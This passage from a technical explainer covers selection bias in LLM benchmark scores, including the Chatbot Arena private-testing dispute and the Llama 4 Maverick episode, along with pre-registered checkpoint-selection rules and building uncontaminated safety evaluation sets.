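| 3 points | 4.8% | 5.9% |

In the third row, choosing the lowest score gives a model about 2.5 points safer than a random pick, but its published rate is still more than a point below its true rate. In the second row, the published rate is almost as low as in the first, but the chosen model is hardly safer than a random pick. Testing the checkpoints on the same prompts helps here too. With a spread of 2 points and errors correlated at 0.8, the winner's published rate averages 6.8% and its true rate 7.1%.

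A developer can estimate which row applies by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured rates. If ten checkpoints, each tested on separate prompts, have rates with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, then the true rates have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2.5^2-1.5^2}=2$ points. This estimate is rough with only ten checkpoints.

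Picking the checkpoint with the best score therefore does no harm, on average, to the quality being scored. The mistake is to publish the same score that was used to pick the checkpoint. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts avoids this.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023 and now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the result to an Elo-like scale, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

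In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena data covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names, then made only one public, and the others never appeared on the leaderboard.

To find out who owned the anonymous models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image understanding. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin, and the researchers could not match 14 further models to a company.

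Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open model appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary competitors.

The paper also includes a short proof that picking the best score inflates it whatever the shape of the errors. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one variant's score is at most $x$. The probability that $N$ independent variants all score at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller whenever $F(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The difference between the expected best score and the expected score of a single variant is

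$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

which is positive if the scores vary at all.

### How much private testing is worth

Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't fit the simulation. They also simulated a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several private variants while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

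They then ran two small tests on the live site. In the first, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two different 32-billion-parameter versions, both finalists inside Cohere. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The intervals around these scores were roughly 20 to 30 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain it. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so the second pair may really differ.

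In its reply, Arena disputes the size of the effect. It points out that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated variants, which determines how large the gain is. Its own analysis gives a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this boost fades as new votes come in. Arena argues that any larger boost has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark is meant to help companies find their best model. It also says that the results for the identical copies were not unusual, because their intervals overlapped.

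The two sides' estimates are closer than they seem. An appendix to the paper estimates the noise in a score after 3,000 votes at 6.3 points, then multiplies it by $\sqrt{2\ln 50}\approx2.8$ to get an inflation of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. That multiplier is an upper bound. The exact expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, which lowers the inflation to about 14 points, compared with Arena's figure of 11.

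The larger numbers depend on real differences between variants. The appendix considers variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 of them and 3,000 votes each, the best observed score would be about 47 points above average, using the exact maximum. About 43 of those points are real and 4 are luck, according to the formula for the winner's lead. Singh and colleagues call the whole amount bias and say it never vanishes, however many votes come in. Arena is right that the bias is small and temporary if bias means only how much the score overstates the chosen model's true strength.

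But the 43 real points still make the comparison of methods unfair, because a company with 50 attempts has a larger tuning budget than a company with one, and the leaderboard doesn't show the difference. Arena is right that overlapping intervals mean the gap between the copies could be noise, but a company exploits that kind of noise when it submits several variants and keeps the highest score.

Who knew about private testing is also in dispute. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, did announce that it worked with companies on preview testing of their latest models. Arena also says any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But in the same reply, it promises to "explicitly state" in a future policy that providers may test multiple variants,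 which suggests the earlier wording was unclear about this.

### What companies learn from the votes

Developers also get data from their private variants. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

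To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples from Arena battles. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

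| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112%, while general knowledge stayed about the same or slipped slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about votes on the live site. That is a fair caveat, but ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, and it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over.

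New votes correct the selection bias from a lucky score, but this advantage remains because it comes from training on the kind of prompts people enter on the site.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, according to the launch announcement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That score put it in second place, but the version people could download was a different model.

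According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena's "style control" adjusted for features such as length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. Arena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

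Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not say that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Its head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly.

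Luck probably explains little of the fall from second to 32nd. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would add about 13 points to the score, which is perhaps a few places. Most of the fall more likely comes from tuning one model for voters and releasing another. Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how much Meta gained from choosing among its private variants because they had no access to those variants' scores. The Decoder also cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally, so a drop of 30 places may be smaller than it sounds.

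### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw one, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. The 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every provider test multiple variants before release, as far as capacity permits. Each variant runs under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it, and Arena shares the result privately.

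Other rules have become stricter. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. A newer, undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

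The written confirmation addresses the Maverick problem. The preliminary label addresses selection bias, but its effectiveness depends on how Arena treats the old votes. If a model is selected based on 2,000 private votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones to the same average, half of the original bias remains. Using only the new votes would remove the bias immediately. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or require companies to disclose how many variants they tried, so readers still can't tell whether a score comes from the best of 27 variants or a single attempt.

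### What carries over to safety benchmarks

The same arithmetic applies to unsafe rates and Arena scores. The Maverick problem can also occur with safety scores, because a developer can publish the score of one checkpoint and release another. Training on prompts that resemble a safety benchmark could also improve scores on that benchmark more than it improves safety elsewhere, although the ArenaHard experiment did not test this.

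Arena's main defence is that it gets new prompts from its users every day, but most safety benchmarks are fixed lists. Rerunning the winning checkpoint on the same list gives new sampled answers, and perhaps new judge labels, but it doesn't remove the bias from the prompts that favoured that checkpoint. Later studies have measured how much bias comes from reusing the same items. However, the checkpoints' scores have more of their errors in common on a fixed list than when they come from separate votes by separate visitors, so the bias may start out smaller.

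Selection is also harder to spot in safety testing. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the variants were running on a public website. A developer that tests 27 checkpoints on a safety benchmark does so on its own computers, and outsiders see only the score it publishes.

The Arena results don't show how large selection bias is in published unsafe rates. An Arena score isn't evidence of safety either, because it measures what visitors prefer. LMArena, as the organisation called itself for a time, described it as "a positive thing" when pre-release testing helps models optimise for people's preferences. That view is reasonable for a chat leaderboard, which ranks models by preference. But a visitor who asks for something harmful may well vote for the model that provides it, so a developer who picks the variant with the most votes could end up with the one that refuses least.

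## Choosing the checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance

A developer who has seen every checkpoint's scores can usually find a reason to report the most flattering one. Committing to a rule before training prevents this, and rivals can apply the same rule to their own runs. Some common rules are better than others. Validation loss is a poor guide, and a careful study of supervised fine-tuning could not show that choosing a checkpoint beats keeping the last one.

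### Five rules applied to one run

Suppose a developer runs DPO for 1,000 steps, saves four checkpoints and scores them on a selection set, a group of prompts used only to choose among candidates.

| Step | Win rate | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 54% | 6% | 9% | 0.60 |
| 500 | 59% | 8% | 6% | 0.61 |
| 750 | 61% | 11% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 12% | 5% | 0.66 |

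Validation loss is the DPO loss on preference pairs that the developer kept out of training. In this example it goes up while the win rate improves, a pattern that Barla and colleagues saw in their own DPO runs. Five common rules then give these results:

| Rule | Step | Win rate | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 1,000 | 58% | 12% | 5% |
| Halfway through the run | 500 | 59% | 8% | 6% |
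| Lowest validation loss | 250 | 54% | 6% | 9% |
| Highest win rate | 750 | 61% | 11% | 5% |
| Highest win rate, with unsafe and over-refusal rates of at most 8% | 500 | 59% | 8% | 6% |

If developer A chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and developer B kept the last checkpoint, A's model would appear twice as safe as B's, even if their training runs were identical.

Keeping the last checkpoint requires no evaluation, so luck in the scores can't influence the choice. The rule only works if the developer also fixes the length of the run in advance. Someone who trains for 500, 750 and 1,000 steps and reports the last checkpoint of whichever run did best has still chosen by score. In this example, the last checkpoint, at step 1,000, also scores worse than the one at step 750, which has a higher win rate, a lower unsafe rate and the same over-refusal rate.

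Taking the checkpoint at a fixed fraction of the run also keeps luck out of the choice. It can avoid the late decline in win rates, but only if the developer knows roughly when the decline starts. In published DPO runs, the decline starts anywhere from a quarter of an epoch to several epochs into training. Here the fixed fraction gives the same checkpoint as the rule with limits, but only by coincidence.

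The rule with limits eliminates steps 750 and 1,000 because they exceed the limit on the unsafe rate, and step 250 because it exceeds the limit on over-refusal. This leaves step 500, which has a win rate two points lower and an unsafe rate three points lower than the checkpoint chosen on win rate alone.

Small details of such a rule matter. Step 500 is exactly at the unsafe limit, so a rule requiring "below 8%" instead of "at most 8%" would exclude every checkpoint. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand what to do if no checkpoint qualifies, and the honest choice is to report that none did. Raising the unsafe limit to 11% after seeing the scores would make step 750 eligible again, which gives the same result as having no limits.

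Both limits are necessary. With only a 7% limit on the unsafe rate, the developer would choose the checkpoint at step 250, which refuses 9% of harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates, so a developer can't rely on limiting one to control the other.

Developers can also build limits into training. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does this for SFT by making helpfulness the objective and adding constraints that the model should refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones. The researchers moved to a larger safety dataset after the constraints did not generalise in early experiments. A model can satisfy a constraint on its training prompts and break it on new ones, so training with constraints doesn't replace checking the finished checkpoints.

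### Writing the rule down

A rule is only useful if two people who apply it to the same run get the same checkpoint. The rule in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) meets this requirement. The researchers set aside 25% of each data source for validation. For every validation pair, they check whether training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, after adjusting for length. They keep the checkpoint where this holds for the largest share of pairs. They break ties by the larger improvement in ranking accuracy, then by the larger average margin.

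This rule relies on a model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between that accuracy and the model's win rate, so the rule can be precise and still select a mediocre checkpoint.

*StageWell* (2026), which introduces a Chinese dataset for psychological support conversations, has a looser rule. There is no validation set for DPO, and the researchers choose a checkpoint by "jointly monitoring" the training loss and an evaluation metric. If the loss keeps falling late in the run while the metric stalls, the metric takes priority, but two people could disagree about when "late" begins. The training software also saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and keeps at most ten to save disk space. If it deletes the oldest first, as such software usually does, only checkpoints from the last 200 steps remain at the end, and the best one may already have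 been deleted.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) comes closer to a rule with limits. Its criteria favor checkpoints that lose at most a little general ability, give fewer wrong answers, refuse unsafe requests and still answer harmless ones. These conditions are sensible, but "a little" needs a number before training starts. Otherwise the developer can treat a three-point loss as minor or serious depending on whether the checkpoint is attractive.

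For the four-checkpoint example, a complete rule might read:

> We will train one run of 1,000 steps, save a checkpoint every 250 steps, and keep all four. We will score each on the selection set with the named judge and discard any with an unsafe rate or over-refusal rate above 8%. From the rest, we will choose the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate against the SFT model, or the earliest if there is a tie. If none is left, we will report that. Otherwise, we will score the chosen checkpoint once on new prompts and publish that score.

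The rule takes a minute to read, and an outsider with the four sets of scores could check that the developer followed it.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

Validation loss is popular because the model doesn't have to write any answers and nobody has to judge them, which can save a lot of work. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers recorded the loss every 200 steps but measured accuracy at only four checkpoints, because each accuracy measurement meant running a software agent through four benchmarks.

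Their results show that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is not always the most accurate. In the SFT stage, validation loss was lowest near step 600 for three versions of their training method. One version was also most accurate there, but the other two were most accurate at step 1,396, after the loss had been rising for nearly 800 steps. Accuracy for those two was still climbing at that point, so it may have peaked later. For the DPO stage, the researchers ignored the loss and chose the checkpoint by accuracy on a development set.

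Mahadik and colleagues provide the largest test for DPO. They compared finished runs with different learning rates and values of $\beta$, so the results concern the choice of settings, not the choice of a checkpoint within one run. They measured the cost of a bad choice as regret:

$$\text{Regret}_i=\frac{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_i}{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is setting $i$'s average score over a group of benchmarks, with scores converted to a common scale. The best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. If the scores were evenly spread, a random pick would have an average regret of about 0.5.

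Across five sizes of Qwen3, choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss was no better than guessing. Its average regret was 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on static ones, such as mathematics and science questions. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks.

Part of the problem is that $\beta$ appears inside the DPO loss, so losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not on the same scale. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked the learning rates separately within each value of $\beta$. The correlation between low loss and good overall scores then ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. In a preliminary experiment, they used a search algorithm to minimize validation loss over 20 trials per model size. This worked better, with an average regret of 0.21 over all benchmarks, but the regret on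 chat benchmarks was still 0.39.

Other training statistics have similar problems. Mahadik and colleagues found that the share of training pairs a model ranks correctly was an excellent guide for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but not for the three larger ones, where the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. A developer who tested this statistic only on small models to save money would have wrongly concluded that it also works for larger ones.

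Researchers also disagree about the reward margin, which measures how far training has separated the better answers from the worse ones. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) keeps the DPO checkpoint where the margin peaks. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, some configurations with higher margins had badly damaged the model's earlier abilities. The difference may come from the data. The first paper builds new pairs from the model's current answers during training, so its margin falls when those answers become nearly identical. The second trains on a fixed set of pairs, where the margin can keep growing while the model gets worse.

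### Does choosing beat the last checkpoint?

The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. In their original set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, so choosing the right checkpoint seemed to offer a large gain.

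They compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint. The first keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The second keeps the one that answers the most validation questions correctly. The third, checkpoint agreement, needs no answer key. It finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that gives the common answer most often.

The main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics across 19 combinations of model, dataset and training method. Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using from 32 to about 310 validation examples, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. The table shows the average differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last two columns use all the validation examples.

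| Rule | Gain from more validation data | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Highest agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation data helped both rules that use the model's answers, and both beat validation loss. But validation loss did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and the other two rules only did about as well as the last checkpoint. A paper that compared its selection method with validation loss alone could therefore report a real improvement even if the method were no better than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no selection rule.

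With only 32 validation examples, the checkpoint chosen by the accuracy rule scored 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, though the interval includes zero. Choosing a checkpoint on so little data may therefore be worse than simply using the last one.

Chang and colleagues say that an interval containing zero is inconclusive and doesn't prove that two rules are equally good. The averages also hide a lot of variation. The accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations and lost in ten.

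The 60-run analysis reused existing runs, so the researchers could have picked a favourable way to analyse the data. To address this, they did 12 new runs on common-sense questions, fixing the whole procedure before training and choosing the checkpoints before testing. Raising the number of validation questions from 32 to 1,024 improved the accuracy rule by 0.87 points and the agreement rule by 0.27. The two rules beat validation loss by 1.05 and 1.08 points. Their advantages over the last checkpoint were 0.09 and 0.12 points, and both intervals again included zero.

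Chang and colleagues also measured how much a developer gains on paper by choosing and scoring on the same questions. Their test works as follows:

1. Split the test questions into two halves at random.
2. Keep the checkpoint that is most accurate on one half.
3. Measure how far it beats the last checkpoint on that half, and then on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat for 200 random splits and average the results.

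Steps 2 and 3 use the same checkpoint, so its true quality can't explain a difference between the halves. Over the 75 runs, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the questions used to select it and by 0.05 points on the others. The average difference between these gains was 1.29 points, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.59, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was selection bias. For the agreement rule, which doesn't use the correct answers, the difference was 0.31 points.

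These effects may be larger or smaller in DPO. The learning rate in these SFT runs fell steadily towards zero, which favours the last checkpoint, and the runs were scored by accuracy on questions with definite answers, not by win rate. DPO win rates often drop late in a run, sometimes by a lot, and a large drop is easy to detect. In the four-checkpoint example, however, step 750 leads the last checkpoint by only three points. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead could be luck. A developer who chooses a checkpoint can help readers judge whether its lead was luck by also scoring the last checkpoint on the new prompts and publishing both results.

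### Choosing the settings

The choice of settings can matter even more than the choice of checkpoint. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mahadik and colleagues report that DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, a win rate of 73.3%. The gap between the best and worst DPO settings was 295 points. If the 176 points belong to the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons against it.

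Settings that worked for somebody else transfer poorly, so a developer can't reliably avoid the problem by committing to them in advance. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of their settings with a different preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and kept everything else nearly the same. They then checked how the setting with the best overall score on the original dataset ranked on the new one.

| Model size | Regret on the new dataset | Correlation between rankings at step 600 and at the end |
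|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was also almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. Running a competing method with the settings from its original paper may therefore seem fair but show the method at its worst.

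The last column of the table, which comes from the original dataset, suggests a better approach. Step 600 is about 30% of the run on that dataset, and the settings were already in roughly their final order by then, especially for the smaller models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at step 600 also finished with the best score.

A developer could use this to write a two-stage rule, such as training 18 settings for 600 steps each, then continuing only the best four to step 2,031. This takes about 16,500 steps, 55% fewer than the 36,600 needed to train all 18 all the way. The developer still has to count all 18 settings in the tuning budget and fix the stopping point beforehand. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat rankings at step 96 of about 469 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final rankings, but by step 144 the correlation was 0.72.

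The developer also has to decide which scores to use when choosing the checkpoint. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was five times the best rate for chat benchmarks.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with a single seed, so some of the apparent failures to transfer could be luck. None of their eleven benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or wrongly refuses harmless ones. We don't know whether safety rankings at 30% of a run predict the final ones. Lu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, because the ranking reversed during training, and the model with slightly more refusals after SFT had clearly fewer after DPO. Until someone tests this, it is safest to use early results to drop settings with poor win rates and to measure safety on the finished runs.

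### What choosing on win rate does to the safety scores

Choosing a checkpoint by its win rate inflates the win rate, but it doesn't directly flatter the unsafe rate. Write the measured unsafe rate of checkpoint $k$ as

$$U_k=u_k+e_k$$

where $u_k$ is the true rate and $e_k$ is the error from a finite test. Selection bias in the unsafe rate arises when the developer's choice favours checkpoints with a lucky $e_k$. If the win rates come from separate prompts, the luck in them has nothing to do with $e_k$. The chosen checkpoint's error then still averages zero, and its measured unsafe rate is a fair estimate of its true one.

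This fails if the two tests overlap. Suppose the win-rate prompts include some of the harmful requests, and the judge prefers refusals on those. A checkpoint that by chance refuses a few more of them in one round of sampling will have both a higher win rate and a lower unsafe rate, so choosing on win rate would favor checkpoints that were lucky on both measures.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate can mean releasing a less safe model than necessary, even when the unsafe rate is estimated fairly. In the four-checkpoint example, step 750 has the highest win rate, but 11% of its answers to harmful prompts are unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found the same conflict between helpfulness and safety when comparing whole methods. Among models built on Llama 2 7B, the one trained with ordinary DPO scored highest for both helpfulness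 and harm, although the scores varied a lot between answers.

Adding limits helps with this problem but creates a smaller one, because the choice now depends partly on the measured unsafe rate. In the earlier example, ten checkpoints each have a true unsafe rate of 10% and their own 400 test prompts. With a limit of 8%, each has about an 11% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. Checkpoints that pass would have a measured unsafe rate of about 7.4% on average, so the developer would think the limit had worked even though their true rate is 10%.

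The remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and treat a result above the limit as a failure. A stricter limit during selection also helps. If the developer accepts only measured rates of up to 6%, a checkpoint with a true rate of 8% has less than a one-in-ten chance of passing. In the four-checkpoint example, however, no checkpoint would pass, because only step 250 has a low enough unsafe rate and it refuses too many harmless prompts. With more test prompts, the developer could set the stricter limit closer to the original one.

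### Reporting the worst checkpoint or the best

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer could report the range of results over all of them. The best end of that range is less trustworthy than the worst end because it can make the run look better than any of its checkpoints. In the four-checkpoint example, the best results are a 61% win rate, a 6% unsafe rate and a 5% over-refusal rate, but no single checkpoint has all three.

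Suppose a customer requires a win rate of at least 60% and unsafe and over-refusal rates of at most 8% each. The best result on each measure meets its requirement, but no single checkpoint meets all three. The worst results are 54%, 12% and 9%, and no single checkpoint has all three of these either. But every checkpoint does at least this well on each measure, so if the worst results had met the requirements, every checkpoint would have too.

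Measurement error makes the asymmetry stronger. For any checkpoint $j$ that the developer might release,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k U_k\big]\ \le\ u_j\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k U_k\big]$$

as long as each measured rate is right on average. The left side holds because the lowest measured rate can never be above checkpoint $j$'s own measured rate, and the right side holds for the mirror-image reason. On average, then, the lowest unsafe rate makes the released model look at least as safe as it really is, and the highest makes it look no safer than it is. For the ten checkpoints with a true rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate averages 7.7% and the highest averages 12.3%. Both are wrong by the same amount, but only the lower figure could lead someone to release a dangerous model.

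The two ends also support different claims about the training recipe. If a retest confirms that one checkpoint gives harmful answers to 12% of harmful requests, the recipe can produce a model that unsafe. But a 6% rate at another checkpoint doesn't show that the recipe reliably produces safe models, because stopping at a different step would have given a different result. The worst result is therefore useful when any checkpoint might be used, for example because the stopping point isn't settled or the developer plans to publish them all.

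Reporting worst-case figures guards against luck, but not against prompts that are too easy or a judge that misses harmful answers. The figures also can't include a bad checkpoint that nobody saved. Any unsafe rate has to appear with the over-refusal rate, and here that should also be the worst-case figure.

Worst-case figures can also make a method look less safe just because it was tested more thoroughly. If the developer in the last calculation tested 100 checkpoints instead of ten, the highest measured rate would average 13.8%, though none of the models had become less safe. To compare worst-case figures fairly, two developers need to test the same number of checkpoints, at the same points in training and with the same number of prompts.

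## Building evaluation sets that played no part in selection

Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes selection bias only if nothing about the new test influenced the choice. This condition can fail if the test reuses prompts or attack templates from the selection set, overlaps with the training data, or relies on the judge used to help pick the checkpoint. A developer must address these problems before the final scoring because they are very hard to correct for afterwards.

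### The procedure in order

The developer needs separate prompts for training, for the selection set and for the report set. They use the report set only to score the checkpoint they have already chosen.

1. Record each prompt's source, the request at its core and any attack template around that request.
2. Group prompts that share a source, request or template, and assign whole groups to training, selection or reporting.
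3. Search for overlaps between the three sets and remove them.
4. Choose a checkpoint on the selection set, using the rule written down before training.
5. Freeze the choice. Record a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes), the system prompt, the sampling settings and the judge's instructions.
6. Score the report set once and publish the result.
7. From the first step onwards, log every access to the report set.

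"Once" means one planned session, which can include the last checkpoint or a rival's model. If the software crashes, the developer can rerun the same frozen checkpoint and note the rerun in the log. But if the developer changes the model after seeing a bad result and scores it again, the report set has become a second selection set, and the developer needs a new report set.

The log has to record when people read the report prompts, as well as when models are scored on them. An engineer who reads the prompts and then writes similar training examples has compromised the set, even without running a model on it. It helps if someone outside the training team keeps the prompts.

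### Splitting by source and attack template

Suppose a team combines 20 attack templates with 50 harmful requests to make 1,000 adversarial prompts. If the team splits the prompts at random, almost every template and request will appear in all three sets. A model that has learned to refuse one template, such as a role-play as a character who has no rules, will score well on the report set even if a different role-play would get it to comply.

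Splitting by both template and request avoids this but leaves out many prompts. The team could give 12 templates and 30 requests to training, four templates and ten requests to selection, and the same numbers to the report set. Only 360 + 40 + 40 = 440 of the 1,000 combinations then have a template and request from the same set. Forty report prompts are too few for a final score, so the team would have to write more requests for those templates. Some of the leftover combinations are still useful after the choice is frozen. For example, combining training templates with report requests shows whether failures come from new subjects or new attacks.

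A random split gives a fair estimate for more prompts of the same kinds, but people usually want to know how a model handles attacks its developer didn't anticipate. Attacks can work in quite different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that role-play, rewording and disguising a request as code suppressed different internal signals of harm and refusal.

The clearest evidence for splitting by type comes from instruction following. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an open recipe for training chat models from Meta's Llama 3.1. One of its tests, IFEval, uses 25 types of instruction that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The team generated training prompts for the same 25 types and built a new test, IFEval-OOD, from 52 other instructions.

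| 8B model after SFT | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| With all the training data | 72.8% | 17.6% |
| Without the synthetic skill data | 53.6% | 18.0% |

The synthetic data, which also covered mathematics and coding, added 19 points on the familiar instruction types and nothing on the new ones. A random split of IFEval-style prompts would not have revealed this gap. Safety training could have the same weakness if its prompts imitate the attacks in a benchmark.

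### Removing overlaps with the training data

Lambert and colleagues publish an exact rule for finding test prompts that overlap with training prompts. A token in a test prompt matches a training prompt if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that appears in both. The test prompt counts as an overlap if more than half of its tokens match the same training prompt. In a 20-token test prompt, a shared run of eight tokens covers 40% and does not count as an overlap, while a shared run of 11 covers 55% and does.

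They treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. They removed every dataset contaminated with an unseen test. For the tests they used during development, they removed the whole dataset if the model could do without it, and otherwise only the matching examples.

Filtering out examples that overlapped with the safety tests removed 5.4% of a dataset of real conversations with GPT-4, compared with 0.7% and 1.1% of two datasets written for safety training. A developer who searches only the safety data could therefore miss most of the overlaps.

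The rule has gaps that matter for safety prompts:

- "How do I pick a lock?" has about seven tokens, so it can never contain a matching run of eight. Short prompts need an exact-match search as well.
- If a 15-token request appears inside two different 300-token role-plays, the shared part is about 5% of the prompt, and the rule misses it. The developer should compare the core requests separately.
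- The 2% threshold allows up to six overlaps with a test of 321 prompts, which is the size of the HarmBench subset that the team used.

The rule also misses paraphrases. Lambert and colleagues tried using embeddings to compare prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. Embeddings could still produce a shortlist for a person to read.

None of this helps if a public test leaked into the base model's pretraining data, which developers often can't search. If two developers start from the same base model, both of their models were at least trained on the same leaked data.

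### Why the judge needs separating too

New prompts don't correct a judge's mistakes. With a term for those mistakes, the measured unsafe rate of checkpoint $k$ becomes

$$U_k = u_k + b_k + e_k$$

where $u_k$ and $e_k$ are again the true rate and the luck of the test, and $b_k$ is the judge's average error on that checkpoint's answers. A new report set gives a new $e_k$ but leaves $b_k$ as it was.

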